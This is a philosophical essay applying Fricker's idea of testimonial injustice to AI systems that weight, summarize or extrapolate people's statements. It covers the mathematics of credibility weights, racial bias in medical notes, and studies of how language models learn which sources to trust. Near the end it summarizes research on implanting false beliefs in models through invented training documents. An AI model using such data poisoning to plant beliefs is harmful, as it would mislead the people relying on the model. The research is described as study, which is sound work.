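# Testimonial injustice in AI systems that aggregate human views

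## What testimonial injustice is and how an AI system weighs people's word

Testimonial injustice is the wrong done to a speaker when a hearer believes them less than the evidence warrants because of prejudice about their group. Miranda Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, gave the idea its standard definition. Gayatri Spivak, Patricia Hill Collins and others had already written about how powerful people ignore or speak over those with less power. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) acknowledges that critics have faulted Fricker for giving Black feminist scholars too little credit. Her vocabulary has still spread. Pettigrew (2023), in *What is the characteristic wrong of testimonial injustice?*, points to work on doctors who discount what certain patients tell them and police officers who discount reports of rape.

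Shops, polling firms and governments now use AI systems to summarize what thousands of people have told them, and these systems give some people's statements more weight than others. The systems learned to handle language from human writing, much of it from the web. Kay and colleagues argue that they also picked up the prejudices in that writing and can undermine the credibility of the groups those prejudices target.

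### Fricker's account

Hearers have to judge quickly whether to believe a speaker. If a stranger at a bus stop says the last bus has gone, the hearer has to decide whether to start walking without being able to check the stranger's record. People in that position fall back on stereotypes, by which Fricker means widely shared associations between a social group and some attribute. She uses the word neutrally. Most patients, for example, believe their family doctor because of a generalization about doctors, and they are usually right to. The generalization covers both whether doctors know what they are talking about and whether they are sincere.

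A stereotype becomes a problem when it carries a prejudice, which Fricker says resists counter-evidence because of some ethically bad feeling about the group. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* illustrates this with a character Fricker borrowed from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly. Solomon grows up in a small rural community believing that women are poor at abstract thought. Nothing around him contradicts the belief, so he is mistaken but not irrational. Then he goes to university and studies beside very able women. If he still holds the belief, he is prejudiced. A stereotype can also influence someone who rejects it. Fricker describes a sincere feminist who reacts badly to female political candidates.

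Less belief than the evidence about the speaker and the claim warrants is a *credibility deficit*. A prejudice about people as members of a social group, such as a race, gender or class, is an *identity prejudice*. Fricker's central case of testimonial injustice joins the two: the speaker suffers a credibility deficit, and the hearer's identity prejudice is the reason. (She generally sees no such wrong in the opposite error, credibility excess.)

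Fricker's first example comes from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr. Ripley*. Dickie Greenleaf has disappeared, and his fiancée, Marge Sherwood, correctly suspects his friend Tom Ripley of murder. Her evidence is that Ripley has rings Dickie had told her he would never take off. Dickie's father dismisses her: "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." Fricker reads the father as a well-meaning man who is trying to steady Marge in her distress and may not notice that he is using her sex to silence her.

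The other example is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, set in Alabama in 1935, where an all-white jury hears the case against Tom Robinson, a Black man accused of raping a white girl, Mayella Ewell. Whoever beat her led with the left fist, but Robinson's left arm has been disabled since a childhood accident. He says under cross-examination that he did odd jobs for Ewell because he felt sorry for her. These jurors take a Black man's pity for a white person as an affront. They lose whatever trust they had begun to feel in him, and they convict him. Fricker insists that the jurors really do disbelieve Robinson, rather than privately thinking him innocent, so the failure lies in their judgment.

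The two hearers make different mistakes. As Pettigrew notes, the jury takes Robinson for a liar, whereas Greenleaf thinks Marge is honest but bad at forming beliefs. If a system reduces a speaker's trustworthiness to one number, nobody looking at that number can tell which of these judgments lowered it.

Many credibility deficits involve no injustice. Fricker imagines an ethicist talking with a man after a web search showed her that his university lists him under medical sciences. When he criticizes moral fictionalism, a topic in her specialty, she gives his view less weight than she would give a fellow ethicist's. He is in fact an ethicist who works on medical ethics in a medical department. She has underrated him through bad luck, which Fricker calls innocent error. If her search had been hopelessly careless, Fricker would fault her for that but still find no testimonial injustice, because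 the mistake did not come from prejudice.

Whether a credibility deficit is a testimonial injustice depends on its cause, not its size. This makes the injustice hard to prove against a person, and harder against a system that can't simply be asked for its reasons (whether a machine can be prejudiced at all is a separate question). It also matters how widely the prejudice affects someone's life. In Fricker's view, referees at a science journal who dogmatically distrust a research method wrong the researchers whose papers they reject, but the effects of that prejudice are limited to the journal. The prejudice against Tom Robinson affects him at work, under the law and in every other part of his life. Fricker calls such cases systematic, and they concern her most.

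### What the speaker loses and what the hearer loses

In Pettigrew's example, Cal, a visitor to Glasgow, is standing outside one railway station and thinks the other is equally likely to be to his left or his right. Elspeth, who lives in the city, tells him it is to the right. Cal's evidence warrants 85% confidence in her answer, and he would have been 85% confident if a man had given it. But he thinks women are worse at giving directions than his evidence shows, so he is only 70% confident.

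Elspeth is the victim here, even though she still knows where the station is and Cal is the one who leaves with less information than she offered him. On Fricker's account, passing on knowledge is part of being a reasoning person, and a hearer who refuses it out of prejudice wrongs the speaker "in her capacity as a knower". This primary harm may lead to others. Some are practical, such as a guilty verdict or a missed promotion. Others are psychological, since a speaker who is rebuffed often enough may lose confidence in beliefs that were sound.

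Pettigrew accepts that Cal wrongs Elspeth but doubts Fricker's explanation that the hearer treats the speaker as a mere source of information and no longer as a fellow inquirer. Suppose Elspeth wears the badge of a mountaineering society. Mountaineers have a good sense of direction, so Cal's evidence now warrants 99% confidence, but prejudice keeps him at 90%. He still thinks she is an excellent guide, quite possibly better than he is. It is hard to maintain that he sees her as less than a full thinking subject, yet he still does her an injustice. This seems to me a good objection to Fricker's explanation, but her definition still applies because prejudice still causes a credibility deficit.

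Testimonial injustice can occur even when the outcome is right. Suppose a woman reports that her husband has threatened her, and a police officer dismisses her report because of a prejudice that women overreact. He sends a patrol anyway, because protocol requires one and he fears trouble if he skips it. She gets the same response that a fair officer would have given her, but Pettigrew judges that the officer has still done her a testimonial injustice. Someone who checked only the station's dispatches would find nothing wrong, and the same is true of someone who checked only an AI system's final answers when those happen to be right.

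But the hearer's loss can be enormous. In 2013 the city council of Flint, Michigan, decided to draw its water from the polluted Flint River. Residents reported discolored tap water that smelled of sewage, and the authorities repeatedly dismissed them until academic investigators found alarming levels of lead. Kay and colleagues treat this as testimonial injustice. Some of the officials also had reputations to protect, so prejudice may not explain all of the disbelief. Whatever the reason, the city dismissed information it needed.

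### Weighting, summarizing and extrapolating

An *aggregator* is an AI system that turns many people's statements into one output. It can weight the statements, summarize them or extrapolate from them. A statement's *credibility weight* is how much it affects the output, whether that weight is set by a formula or implicit in the model's behavior.

Amazon gives some reviews more weight than others when it computes a product's star rating. Newer reviews count for more than older ones, because products change, and reviews from verified buyers count for more than the rest. Neither rule looks unjust, since a review's age and whether the purchase was verified both bear on its value as evidence. Unequal weights are not unjust as long as they track such differences.

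Amazon also shows shoppers a short AI-written paragraph above the reviews that summarizes the features and opinions customers mention often. Governments now use AI to summarize people's views on more serious matters. *Consult* (2026), a British tool, helps officials analyze responses to public consultations, and a rollout across government is planned for 2027. A summary doesn't show how much weight each response received, but a response that isn't reflected in it at all has had a weight of zero, whatever the reason.

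Extrapolating goes beyond anything the speakers have said. Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, report that Gallup interviewed about 1,000 members of its American panel in depth, starting in the fall of 2025, and used the interviews to build AI agents that predict how people would answer new questions. Gallup found the early results close enough to human answers to continue, but says it will not use simulated responses for its published population estimates. That caution looks wise, since Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports for a Pew Research Center team that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly and are especially prone to error about some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Such errors replace some people's actual word with a worse guess about it, but they are not yet a credibility deficit, because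 a model can misjudge what people think without doubting anything they said.

All three operations can take in both testimony and votes. *Testimony* is a statement that a person offers as true, whether about the facts, their own experience or what is right. A hearer can believe or doubt testimony, whereas a vote is simply counted. An election official should give every ballot full weight, even if a voter seems unreliable, but a juror has to judge how much weight each witness deserves. Preferences mostly belong with votes. If a resident wants a later bus, the planner's task is to count that preference alongside others, not to decide whether it is true.

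In practice, people mix factual claims with requests. "The last bus leaves before my shift ends, so please run a later one" contains a claim about the timetable and a request. A planner who counts the request but ignores the claim treats the speaker only as a voter, though they are also a witness. The more common mistake may be to assume that counting everyone once is enough to be fair to them, when it is enough only for their votes and doesn't show whether anyone believed what they said.

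### Five witnesses against one

Simple arithmetic shows how much discounting a speaker's word reduces its effect. Suppose an aggregator starts by treating yes and no as equally likely answers to a question, so the odds are 1 to 1. Suppose it also treats a speaker as right with probability *q*, whichever answer is true. When that speaker says yes, the aggregator multiplies the odds in favor of yes by *q*/(1 − *q*). For a speaker it treats as 90% reliable, the factor is 0.9/0.1, or 9, so one such speaker saying yes raises the odds to 9 to 1, a probability of 0.90.

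If five people say yes, each from independent observation, and the system treats each as only 60% reliable, each answer multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Together they multiply the odds by 1.5 to the fifth power, about 7.6. Starting from even odds, this gives a probability of about 0.88, which is still lower than the probability after one believed witness says yes.

| Reliability the system assigns to each speaker | Factor per speaker | Belief after one "yes" | Belief after five |
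|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 70% | 2.33 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.90 | 0.99998 |

The effect is starker when speakers disagree. Suppose the five say yes and one speaker rated at 90% says no. The odds of yes are then 7.6 to 9, so the system leans slightly toward no, giving yes a probability of about 0.46. If all six were actually 90% reliable, the evidence would favor yes by more than 6,500 to 1. Cal's milder prejudice works the same way. If two women independently pointed him to the right, he would be about 84% confident in that direction, slightly less than if one man had done so.

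The multiplication assumes that the speakers do not share a source of error. Five people who repeat one rumor are closer to one witness than to five, so it isn't wrong for a system to give them less combined weight. That would have been a weak reason to discount the complaints in Flint, because the people complaining were each looking at their own tap.

If a model rates a speaker as 50% reliable, that speaker's word has no effect, however many such speakers there are. Language models sometimes assign exactly that value. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) had models judge which of two urns a colored chip came from, partly on the word of a reporter who had drawn a chip of their own. Only the description of the reporter changed. One OpenAI model, set to reason at length, rated a reporter described as Black as 50% reliable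 in 46% of sessions, compared with 9% for a reporter described as white. In the sessions where it did assess the reporter, it trusted the one described as Black slightly more. Other models behaved differently, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 never disregarded a report. Arnold and colleagues attribute the pattern to training meant to keep models from using race in their judgments, so the cause of this credibility deficit is not quite the one in Fricker's definition.

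Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) describes a far more ambitious aggregator, which exists only as a proposal. A powerful AI should, he suggested, serve what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and "had grown up farther together", to the extent that their extrapolated wishes agree. The strength and clarity of those wishes would count as well as the number of people who share them, so a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one of 60%.

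Cal can find out that he was wrong about Elspeth by turning right and walking to the station. An aggregator that reads consultation responses, or models what people would come to think is right, often has no comparable way to check its judgments. It learned how to weigh people's word from people who share Cal's prejudice and others like it. How could such a system detect and correct a prejudice that it learned from the people whose views it aggregates?

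## Whether a machine can do this wrong, and whether credibility is scarce

Fricker wrote her definition for human hearers, and it fits an aggregator badly in two ways. She treats prejudice as partly a matter of feeling, and software may not have feelings. She also holds that when a hearer believes one person too much, nobody else loses by it.

### Prejudice without ill will

Maitra (2010), in *The Nature of Epistemic Injustice*, examines Fricker's full definition of a prejudiced stereotype. The stereotype must be widely held and disparaging, and it must resist counter-evidence "owing to an ethically bad affective investment", such as contempt for women.

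A language model can easily meet part of this. It learned from what many people wrote, so it may have picked up disparaging associations that are widely held. In a sense it may also resist counter-evidence. Its parameters usually stay fixed once training ends, so a thousand accurate reports from women will not change how it treats the next woman's report in a new conversation unless someone retrains it. But the reason for this is the way the software works, and contempt has nothing to do with it. Fricker insists that the "ethical poison" in testimonial injustice has to come from the hearer's own judgment. On a strict reading, then, the model resembles Solomon before he left for university, when he was wrong about women but not yet prejudiced. (The comparison is a little generous, since the model's training text contains plenty of evidence against the stereotype.)

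Maitra thinks the definition excuses too many people. Suppose David believes that Black people are lazy because of a few unemployed residents in his building. He would drop the belief if he met his other Black neighbors, who would prove him wrong, but he avoids them because he dislikes Black people. He does not resist counter-evidence, yet he is obviously prejudiced. A company that never tested its model on some group's speech would be in David's position if it skipped the test because it despised the group, but not if it did so to save money.

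Another of Maitra's cases involves no ill will. Simon is a white business owner in a segregated society, where schools for Black children teach little beyond basic reading and arithmetic. Arthur, who is Black, applies for an accounting job and truthfully says he can do the work, having taught himself. Simon doesn't believe him, relying on a generalization that is accurate in that society. But Arthur still isn't believed about his own abilities, and other employers are likely to react as Simon did. Maitra takes the similarity in harm as some reason to think the wrong is the same too, but admits that it doesn't settle the question. Simon's reasoning is close to what a statistical model does.

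The role the hearer has taken on also matters. Maitra argues that the jurors at Tom Robinson's trial would still have wronged him if they had stopped listening out of laziness, because jurors undertake to weigh what witnesses tell them. Someone who skips an online column by a writer whose politics she distrusts has no such duty to the writer. A government that runs a public consultation and has a model read the responses seems much closer to the jurors, because it asked people to respond.

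### Who the hearer is

Software that feels no contempt may still have learned from the writing of people who did. Fricker's *Silence and Institutional Prejudice* describes prejudicial stereotypes as part of the social air everyone breathes. A member of an appointments panel may have no ageist beliefs and still warm to the younger of two applicants, because the stereotype of the slow older worker affects how they come across. If the stereotype is still a prejudice when it influences that panelist, it is hard to see why it would stop being one when software absorbs it from text. The panelist, though, can notice the influence and correct for it, which is part of why we hold people responsible for such judgments.

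The same essay argues that institutions can be unjust hearers. In April 1993 a gang of white teenagers murdered Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager, at a bus stop in London. His friend Duwayne Brooks, who is also Black, was the chief witness. The public inquiry led by Sir William Macpherson found that officers at the scene did not follow up what Brooks told them, although he knew where the attackers had last been seen. It called the Metropolitan Police institutionally racist. On Fricker's account, an officer with no racist views at home may go along with a culture of racist jokes and stereotypes at work because that is part of being one of the team. The group can then have a prejudice that few of its members hold privately.

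Blame for testimonial injustice doesn't extend to software on its own. Fricker's *Can There Be Institutional Virtues?* (2009) separates an institution's procedures from the people who carry them out. People might call a child protection service negligent if it had no way of passing on cases when a social worker fell ill, but Fricker says the procedure can't literally be negligent, because it is not an agent and has no will. She also imagines a debating society whose members are all prejudiced, but in opposite directions, so that their debates come out neutral. The society deserves no credit for this neutrality, because it is only a by-product. By the same reasoning, a model deserves no blame for a bias that it picked up from millions of writers. But a city council that uses the model to sort complaints consists of people, who can be blamed.

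In *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions*, Elizabeth Anderson (2012) calls for social systems that gather and assess testimony justly, as well as virtuous individual hearers. Fricker came to accept that testimonial injustice can be structural as well as a matter between two people. She credits Anderson with the idea in her keynote abstract in the program for the University of Bristol conference *Understanding Epistemic Injustice*. On a structural account, Arthur's story can be a case of testimonial injustice even if nobody in it is a bigot. Maitra notes that prejudice against Black people is built into Simon's society even though Simon himself has none.

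### The case for calling it statistical bias

An engineer might accept all of this and still see no need for the moral language. On this view, the model underestimates how reliable some speakers are, so the engineer should measure the error for each group and reduce it. The error is a fault to correct, like that of a kitchen scale that reads light, and doesn't wrong anyone. Fricker's early position supports this argument, because she held that an ethically innocent mistake cannot wrong the speaker. *Testimonial Injustice and Mutual Recognition*, which draws on T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, also supports it. The paper locates the wrong in the hearer's inability to justify the response to the speaker, and software does not justify its responses to anyone.

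Who is right makes little difference to detecting and correcting a credibility deficit, because the deficit is the same size whatever we call it. But the two descriptions lead to different conclusions in at least three kinds of case.

Simon would do well on a test of accuracy, since his generalization is true of most of the people it covers. If Arthur has a complaint, it is that Simon didn't try to find out whether Arthur was an exception. An engineer who looks only for inaccurate generalizations will miss that complaint.

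The descriptions also differ over what should happen afterward. Fixing the model in its next release deals with the bias, but a person whose complaint the old version discounted may still be owed a fresh hearing. Fricker adds a political argument that people are free only if they can contest wrongful treatment, which they cannot do if the body that receives their complaint won't believe them. That argument applies whether or not the disbelief comes with any feeling.

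Saying that a model is biased does not identify who is responsible. The most defensible position seems to be that the model does no wrong by itself, but people can do wrong by relying on it. The organization that used software in place of human listeners would then have to answer for the wrong. This position also covers cases like Arnold and colleagues' urn experiment, where a model often gave no weight to a reporter described as Black even though prejudice was apparently not the cause.

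### How writers on AI classify the case

Published accounts of epistemic injustice in AI mostly agree that something of this kind happens, but they disagree about who does it and what goes wrong.

Kay and colleagues come closest to treating the model as the wrongdoer. They call it an "unwitting perpetrator" of *amplified testimonial injustice*, which occurs when a generative model reproduces and magnifies prejudices from its training data. In *manipulative* testimonial injustice, by contrast, people deliberately use a model to fabricate prejudiced content. Their other two categories cover models that lack the concepts to interpret some people's experiences and unequal access to information, neither of which is about disbelief.

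Miragoli, in *Conformism, Ignorance & Injustice*, puts less emphasis on prejudice and more on rarity. Machine learning finds patterns by how often they occur, so a system handles common information well and uncommon information badly. Miragoli calls this *epistemic conformism*, meaning that the system treats information as relevant only if, and because, it is statistically dominant. In one of the paper's examples, a fully automated procedure rejects the application of Negasi, an Ethiopian asylum seeker in Germany whose story is true and whose credentials are in order. *Testimonial spurning* is Miragoli's name for the injustice of being unable to obtain with one's words what one has a right to. The argument needs only an analogy between software and a conformist person, so it leaves open whether an AI system can know or judge. On this account, a group can lose out simply because it wrote less,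 even if nobody wrote anything hostile about it.

In Pozzi (2024), *Machine Learning-Induced Epistemic Injustice in Medicine and Healthcare*, the hearer is still a human. A system scores a patient as likely to misuse opioids, which contradicts what the patient says, and the doctor believes the score by default and withholds the medication. Pozzi holds that the system can devalue the patient's testimony whether or not the score is accurate, and that the problem cannot be reduced to bias. This goes a little too far if it means that accuracy never matters, because a doctor who gives a well-tested score its proper weight is following the evidence. The injustice is easier to see when the doctor treats the score as final and stops considering what the patient says.

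Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, tries to fit such accounts into one scheme. Anything that wrongs someone as a knower counts as epistemic injustice, and each type can be interpersonal or systemic, and incidental or structural. The scheme is broader than Fricker's central case because it includes wrongs that don't involve a social group, such as refusing to believe that a housemate has washed the dishes because of a fixed idea that this particular person never cleans up. Mollema defines interpersonal injustice as holding between two knowers and systemic injustice as holding between two classes of knowers. If a model is not a knower, the injustice must therefore hold between the people who use the model and the people it assesses.

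Kay and colleagues say that when an algorithm is involved, the injustice also requires a credibility excess, meaning that someone trusts the algorithm too much. Pozzi's doctor illustrates this condition, since the patient loses credibility because the score gains it. Fricker denied that giving one party more credibility generally leaves less for another.

### Whether one speaker's gain is another's loss

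Fricker rejected the idea that the rules of fair distribution apply to credibility. Wealth and health care are finite, so one person's large share may leave too little for others. She sees no such competition for credibility, because a hearer only has to believe each speaker as much as the evidence supports. If hearers believe a man too readily because of his accent, people may complain that this is unjust, but on Fricker's view he has taken nothing from the next speaker.

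Excess credibility can even be a burden. Fricker describes a family doctor whose patients trust him on questions that call for a specialist. She allows one special case in which excess is an injustice, and the victim is still the person who receives it. In that case, a member of a ruling elite hears so much undeserved agreement while growing up that he becomes closed-minded and impervious to criticism.

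José Medina rejects this picture without claiming that credibility is scarce. In Medina (2011), *The relevance of credibility excess in a proportional view of epistemic injustice*, excess credibility is an undeserved privilege and part of the same social pattern as other people's deficits. Judging someone credible is always partly a comparison, which Medina illustrates by returning to *To Kill a Mockingbird*. The jurors had to choose between Robinson's word and that of his white accusers, so a study of the trial that looked only at how little the jurors believed Robinson would leave out how much they believed his accusers.

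David Coady's *Epistemic injustice as distributive injustice* (2017) goes further and challenges Fricker's line between discriminatory and distributive injustice. Coady thinks credibility is clearly finite, because no hearer could give everyone the maximum, and it would be irrational to try. That is true, but such a limit doesn't make credibility a fixed total that everyone has to share. A teacher can't rationally give every essay full marks either, yet raising one student's mark need not lower anyone else's.

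In *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods*, Jennifer Lackey gives cases where people do compete for credibility. She imagines male scientists who judge their female colleagues' reliability correctly but overrate their own. None of the women suffers a credibility deficit by Fricker's standard, but the men believe themselves whenever the two sides disagree, so the women might as well have been underrated. Lackey compares this to a tax break. If every citizen is owed $10,000, and Black citizens get that amount while white citizens get $20,000 because of their race, the Black citizens have a complaint even though they received what they were due.

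Lackey treats credibility as scarce in some cases but not others. If two people disagree about whether a restaurant is open, one may have outdated information, and a hearer can still trust both. Credibility is scarce when a woman reports that an acquaintance raped her in their only sexual encounter and he says they had consensual sex several times. Barring very unusual circumstances, one of them is lying, so believing either means disbelieving the other. Credibility is also scarce when the number of places is limited. If only five scientists in a group can count as its experts and the men are overrated, the women may all be left out.

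Fricker later accepted, in her abstract for *Epistemic justice as a condition of political freedom?*, that epistemic injustice can take a distributive form. But she means the unfair distribution of goods such as education and information, which is not the same as conceding that credibility is scarce. *Scarcity in the Credibility Economy* (2025) suggests that the two sides have partly been arguing about different things. Its mathematical analysis finds two notions of credibility in the debate, and whether credibility is scarce depends on which one is meant.

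### When the weights have to add up to 100%

With an aggregator, there is often no need to argue about which notion applies, because the formula decides it. Many aggregators give each speaker a score and then *normalize* the scores, which means dividing each one by the total so that the resulting weights add up to 100%. Any weighted average does this. If speaker *i* has score *s*ᵢ, that speaker's weight is

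*w*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ / (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ).

Suppose four speakers each have a score of 1, so each holds 25% of the weight. If the system triples the first speaker's score because it associates their accent with education, the total rises from 4 to 6. The first speaker then holds 50% of the weight, and each of the others falls to 16.7%, although their own scores have not changed.

| What happens to the scores | Scores | First speaker's weight | Each other speaker's weight |
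|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 25% | 25% |
| The first is tripled | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 50% | 16.7% |
| The others are cut to a third | 1, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 50% | 16.7% |
| The first is tripled and the others are halved | 3, ½, ½, ½ | 66.7% | 11.1% |

The second and third rows end in the same weights, so the three speakers lose the same influence in both. Fricker would find a testimonial injustice in the third row, if prejudice caused the cut, but not in the second. Someone who could see only the weights could not tell the two cases apart.

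The loss changes the answer. Suppose the four are estimating how many times the late bus failed to come last month. The first speaker says 2 and the others say 10. With equal weights the average is 8, and with the accent bonus it is 6.

Overrating one speaker in a large crowd does little damage. Among 1,000 people with equal scores, tripling one score lowers everyone else's weight from 0.1% to about 0.0998%. A prejudice in favor of a group is far more serious. If the system triples the scores of 500 of the 1,000, the other 500 each lose half their weight, and their combined share falls from 50% to 25%.

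Fricker's view does fit some aggregators. In the odds calculation used earlier for the five witnesses, each speaker has a separate factor, and raising one leaves the others unchanged. Overrating one speaker does not harm the others if everyone agrees, but it can still outweigh them when they disagree, as in Lackey's laboratory example. Suppose three speakers say yes and one says no, all rated 70% reliable, and the system starts from even odds. It gives yes a probability of about 0.84. If it overrates the lone dissenter at 95%, the probability of yes drops to about 0.40, even though it weighs the other three as before.

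A designer who wants to repair such a system therefore has to look for people it has marked up as well as people it has marked down. *Adjust Both*, a master's thesis, argues that correcting a deficit may not be enough if someone else's excess is still larger. In the last row of the table, restoring the three halved scores to 1 raises each of those speakers' weights from 11.1% to 16.7%. Their weights return to 25% only if the designer also removes the accent bonus.

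## How language models learn whom to believe

A designer who finds an accent bonus in a formula can delete it. Language models rarely offer anything so convenient. When a model reads consultation responses, the weight it gives each one depends on habits it picked up in training, which nobody wrote down and which sit somewhere among billions of parameters. (Other systems compute people's reliability by formula, which brings problems of its own.)

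### From text to model

Developers begin by training a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of documents. When the model gives the actual next word too little probability, training adjusts its parameters to make that word slightly more probable. Nobody labels the speakers in these documents as credible or not, but reports of what people said often show how others received it: whom the writer quoted, whose statements the writer later corrected, and whether the writer used "stated" or "claimed".

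Words that show whether a writer believes a speaker help a language model predict the text that follows. A reporter who writes that a protester "claimed" a bridge was unsafe is more likely than usual to follow with a rebuttal, so a model predicts better if it assigns a rebuttal a higher probability after "claimed". If reporters use that word more often for protesters than for ministers, the model predicts better still if it raises that probability as soon as the word "protester" appears.

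Suppose the tenants of two housing estates send in equally accurate complaints about damp. Without visiting, clerks mark 40% of the complaints from the first estate "no fault found", and 20% of those from the second. A model trained to predict the text of these files does best if it assigns that phrase twice the probability for the first estate. This accurately reflects what the clerks did, but the files don't distinguish false complaints from true ones that clerks dismissed. If the council later asks the model which new complaints look serious, it may treat tenants of the first estate as less credible. That depends partly on later training, in which developers turn the text predictor into an assistant.

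*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that a model can pick up a belief from reactions that presuppose it. A model could therefore come to believe that those tenants exaggerate without the clerks ever having written it.

### Doubt in medical records

The clearest evidence that real documents contain such patterns comes from medicine. In *Testimonial Injustice: Linguistic Bias in the Medical Records of Black Patients and Women*, Beach, Saha and colleagues (2021) analyzed 9,251 notes by 165 physicians at one academic clinic in 2017. The notes were about 3,374 patients, 74% of them Black and the rest white.

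The researchers first read 600 notes closely and found three ways in which physicians distanced themselves from what patients said. *Evidentials* present information as hearsay, as in "the patient reports that the headache started yesterday". Judgment words such as "claims" and "insists" express doubt more openly. Quotation marks can also suggest doubt, as when a note says that a patient had a "reaction" to a drug. The researchers then used software to search the notes for all three.

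Notes about Black patients had 25% higher odds of containing a judgment word than notes about white patients, and 48% higher odds of containing a quotation. They also had 0.32 more evidentials on average. Notes about women differed from notes about men only in having 22% higher odds of containing a quotation.

These figures are adjusted for the writing habits of individual physicians. Without that adjustment, the gap in evidentials was 1.52 per note, nearly five times as large, because Black patients were more likely to see physicians who wrote this way about all their patients. A model trained on the notes would be exposed to the larger, unadjusted gap.

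Wording of this kind doesn't always express doubt. Medical students learn to write "denies" and "reports" routinely, and Lee, Aysola and colleagues (2024), in *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt*, found at least one such term in 71% of 54,936 hospital admission notes. The odds of a note containing one were still 21% higher for Black patients. Use of words like "a" and "the" did not differ by race, which suggests the gap was not just a general difference in how clinicians wrote. Quotations are harder to interpret. *How Do Clinicians Use Quotations in Goals of Care Notes?* also found more of them in Black patients' notes, but they mostly recorded feelings and family preferences.

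*Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* (Beach, Harrigian and colleagues, 2025) therefore left out quotations and evidentials and counted only terms that bear directly on credibility, such as "poor historian", medical shorthand for a patient who gives an unreliable account. Only 0.82% of 13 million notes contained a term that undermined the patient's credibility, but the odds were 29% higher for Black patients than for white patients. They were 50% higher for words that cast doubt on competence, as Greenleaf doubted Marge Sherwood's, and 16% higher for words that cast doubt on sincerity, as the jury doubted Tom Robinson's. Compared with white patients, Asian patients had 15% lower odds of undermining language and 30% higher odds of praise such as "good historian".

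None of these studies could check whether the patients were right. They show that clinicians expressed more doubt about some groups. It is reasonable to infer that the extra doubt was unwarranted, particularly from the 2025 study, which adjusted for insurance, substance use disorders, severe mental illness and the type of department.

Readers can pick up doubt from a note. In an earlier randomized experiment, physicians who read a stigmatizing note about a hypothetical patient thought worse of the patient and prescribed less pain medication than those who read a neutral one. Software can also learn to recognize doubtful wording. To find the credibility terms, Beach and colleagues fine-tuned Clinical BERT, a language model already trained on hospital notes, on excerpts that people had labeled. It was 92% accurate at a task that required distinguishing "he insists he has stopped drinking",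 which hints at disbelief, from "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist", which doesn't. Learning to detect disbelief doesn't mean the model would treat the patient's account as less credible.

A model may also give less weight to information simply because a writer presents it as hearsay. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked models how likely a conclusion was before and after giving them one more sentence. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but less strongly after news of a water-splashing festival nearby. Jhang presented the added sentence either as something the model had learned or with the words "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 setups, the hearsay version changed the model's probability by 2.0 to 8.9 points less than the other version did. The typical change was 16 to 29 points.

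It is sensible for a model to give somewhat less weight to a claim from an anonymous "someone". But if a physician writes "she has a headache" about one patient and "she reports a headache" about another, a model that summarizes both notes might give the second patient's headache less weight. Deleting names and races from the notes would not prevent this. Jhang tested everyday scenes, so applying the result to medical notes is a plausible conjecture.

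### Learning which sources to trust

Models can also learn during training that some sources deserve more trust than others. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) demonstrated this with a 2.8-billion-parameter language model and facts about famous people, whose names they replaced with made-up aliases.

Some of the training documents stated whom an alias stood for. Each of these began with one of two tags, which were random strings of letters. Statements under one tag always agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the data, and statements under the other never did. In a second round, the model was trained on new statements under both tags, about people who had not appeared earlier in the experiment, with no questions and answers to check them against. The model learned more from statements under the tag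 that had been reliable before, although it had not been instructed to and the second round did not reward it for doing so.

The effect was small but stronger in larger models. On one test, the model did better with a tag it had never seen than with the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain why.

In that experiment "reliable" meant agreeing with the rest of the training data, which is the only kind of reliability a text predictor can detect. In ordinary documents, a group's statements may conflict with the rest because they are false or because the other writers did not believe the group. Text written in Flint before the academic investigators arrived would have shown officials repeatedly contradicting residents. A model trained on it could have learned to treat the residents as unreliable, and would then have learned less from their later statements.

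However, the style of a document may matter more during training than the name on it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) studied how to implant false facts in a model by training it on invented documents. Attributing the claims to famous people and institutions, to fictional ones or to nobody in particular made little difference to how firmly the model held the false fact. Replacing technical language with plain language did weaken the belief on some tests, though one of those tests itself used highly technical language.

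### Which sources finished models prefer

Most experiments on how trained models treat attributed sources vary the source's institution or track record, or the style of the report, but not the speaker's social group. The preferences they reveal are therefore not evidence of identity prejudice.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, had 13 models choose between two conflicting claims about invented people, buildings and events. They measured how much a model's probability for an answer changed when they added sources to the claims. For example, if a model gives two founding dates 50% each without sources, then gives one date 70% when a government agency supports it and a social media user supports the other, its measured preference for the agency is 20 points.

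Overall, the models preferred information from government agencies, followed by newspapers, and ranked named individuals and social media users lowest. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. This preference may be sound for founding dates, which agencies keep on file, but it would be less so for a consultation in which residents describe their own street. Repeating the less credible source's information could also reverse the ranking. Varying a named person's gender or age had only weak effects.

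Models can prefer official-looking sources and still fail to tell good ones from bad. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) attributed claims to real news websites and found that models did not update more on claims from the more reliable sites. Bigger and newer models did no better, but explicitly telling models to assess reliability first helped. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), a test of media literacy, no model consistently chose the trustworthy source over the dubious one. Llama models tended to favor the first source they were shown, and GPT-4o often favored the last.

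Models do better when the prompt states how reliable a source is. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) gave models the percentage of earlier questions a source had answered correctly, and the models followed the source's claims more often as that percentage rose.

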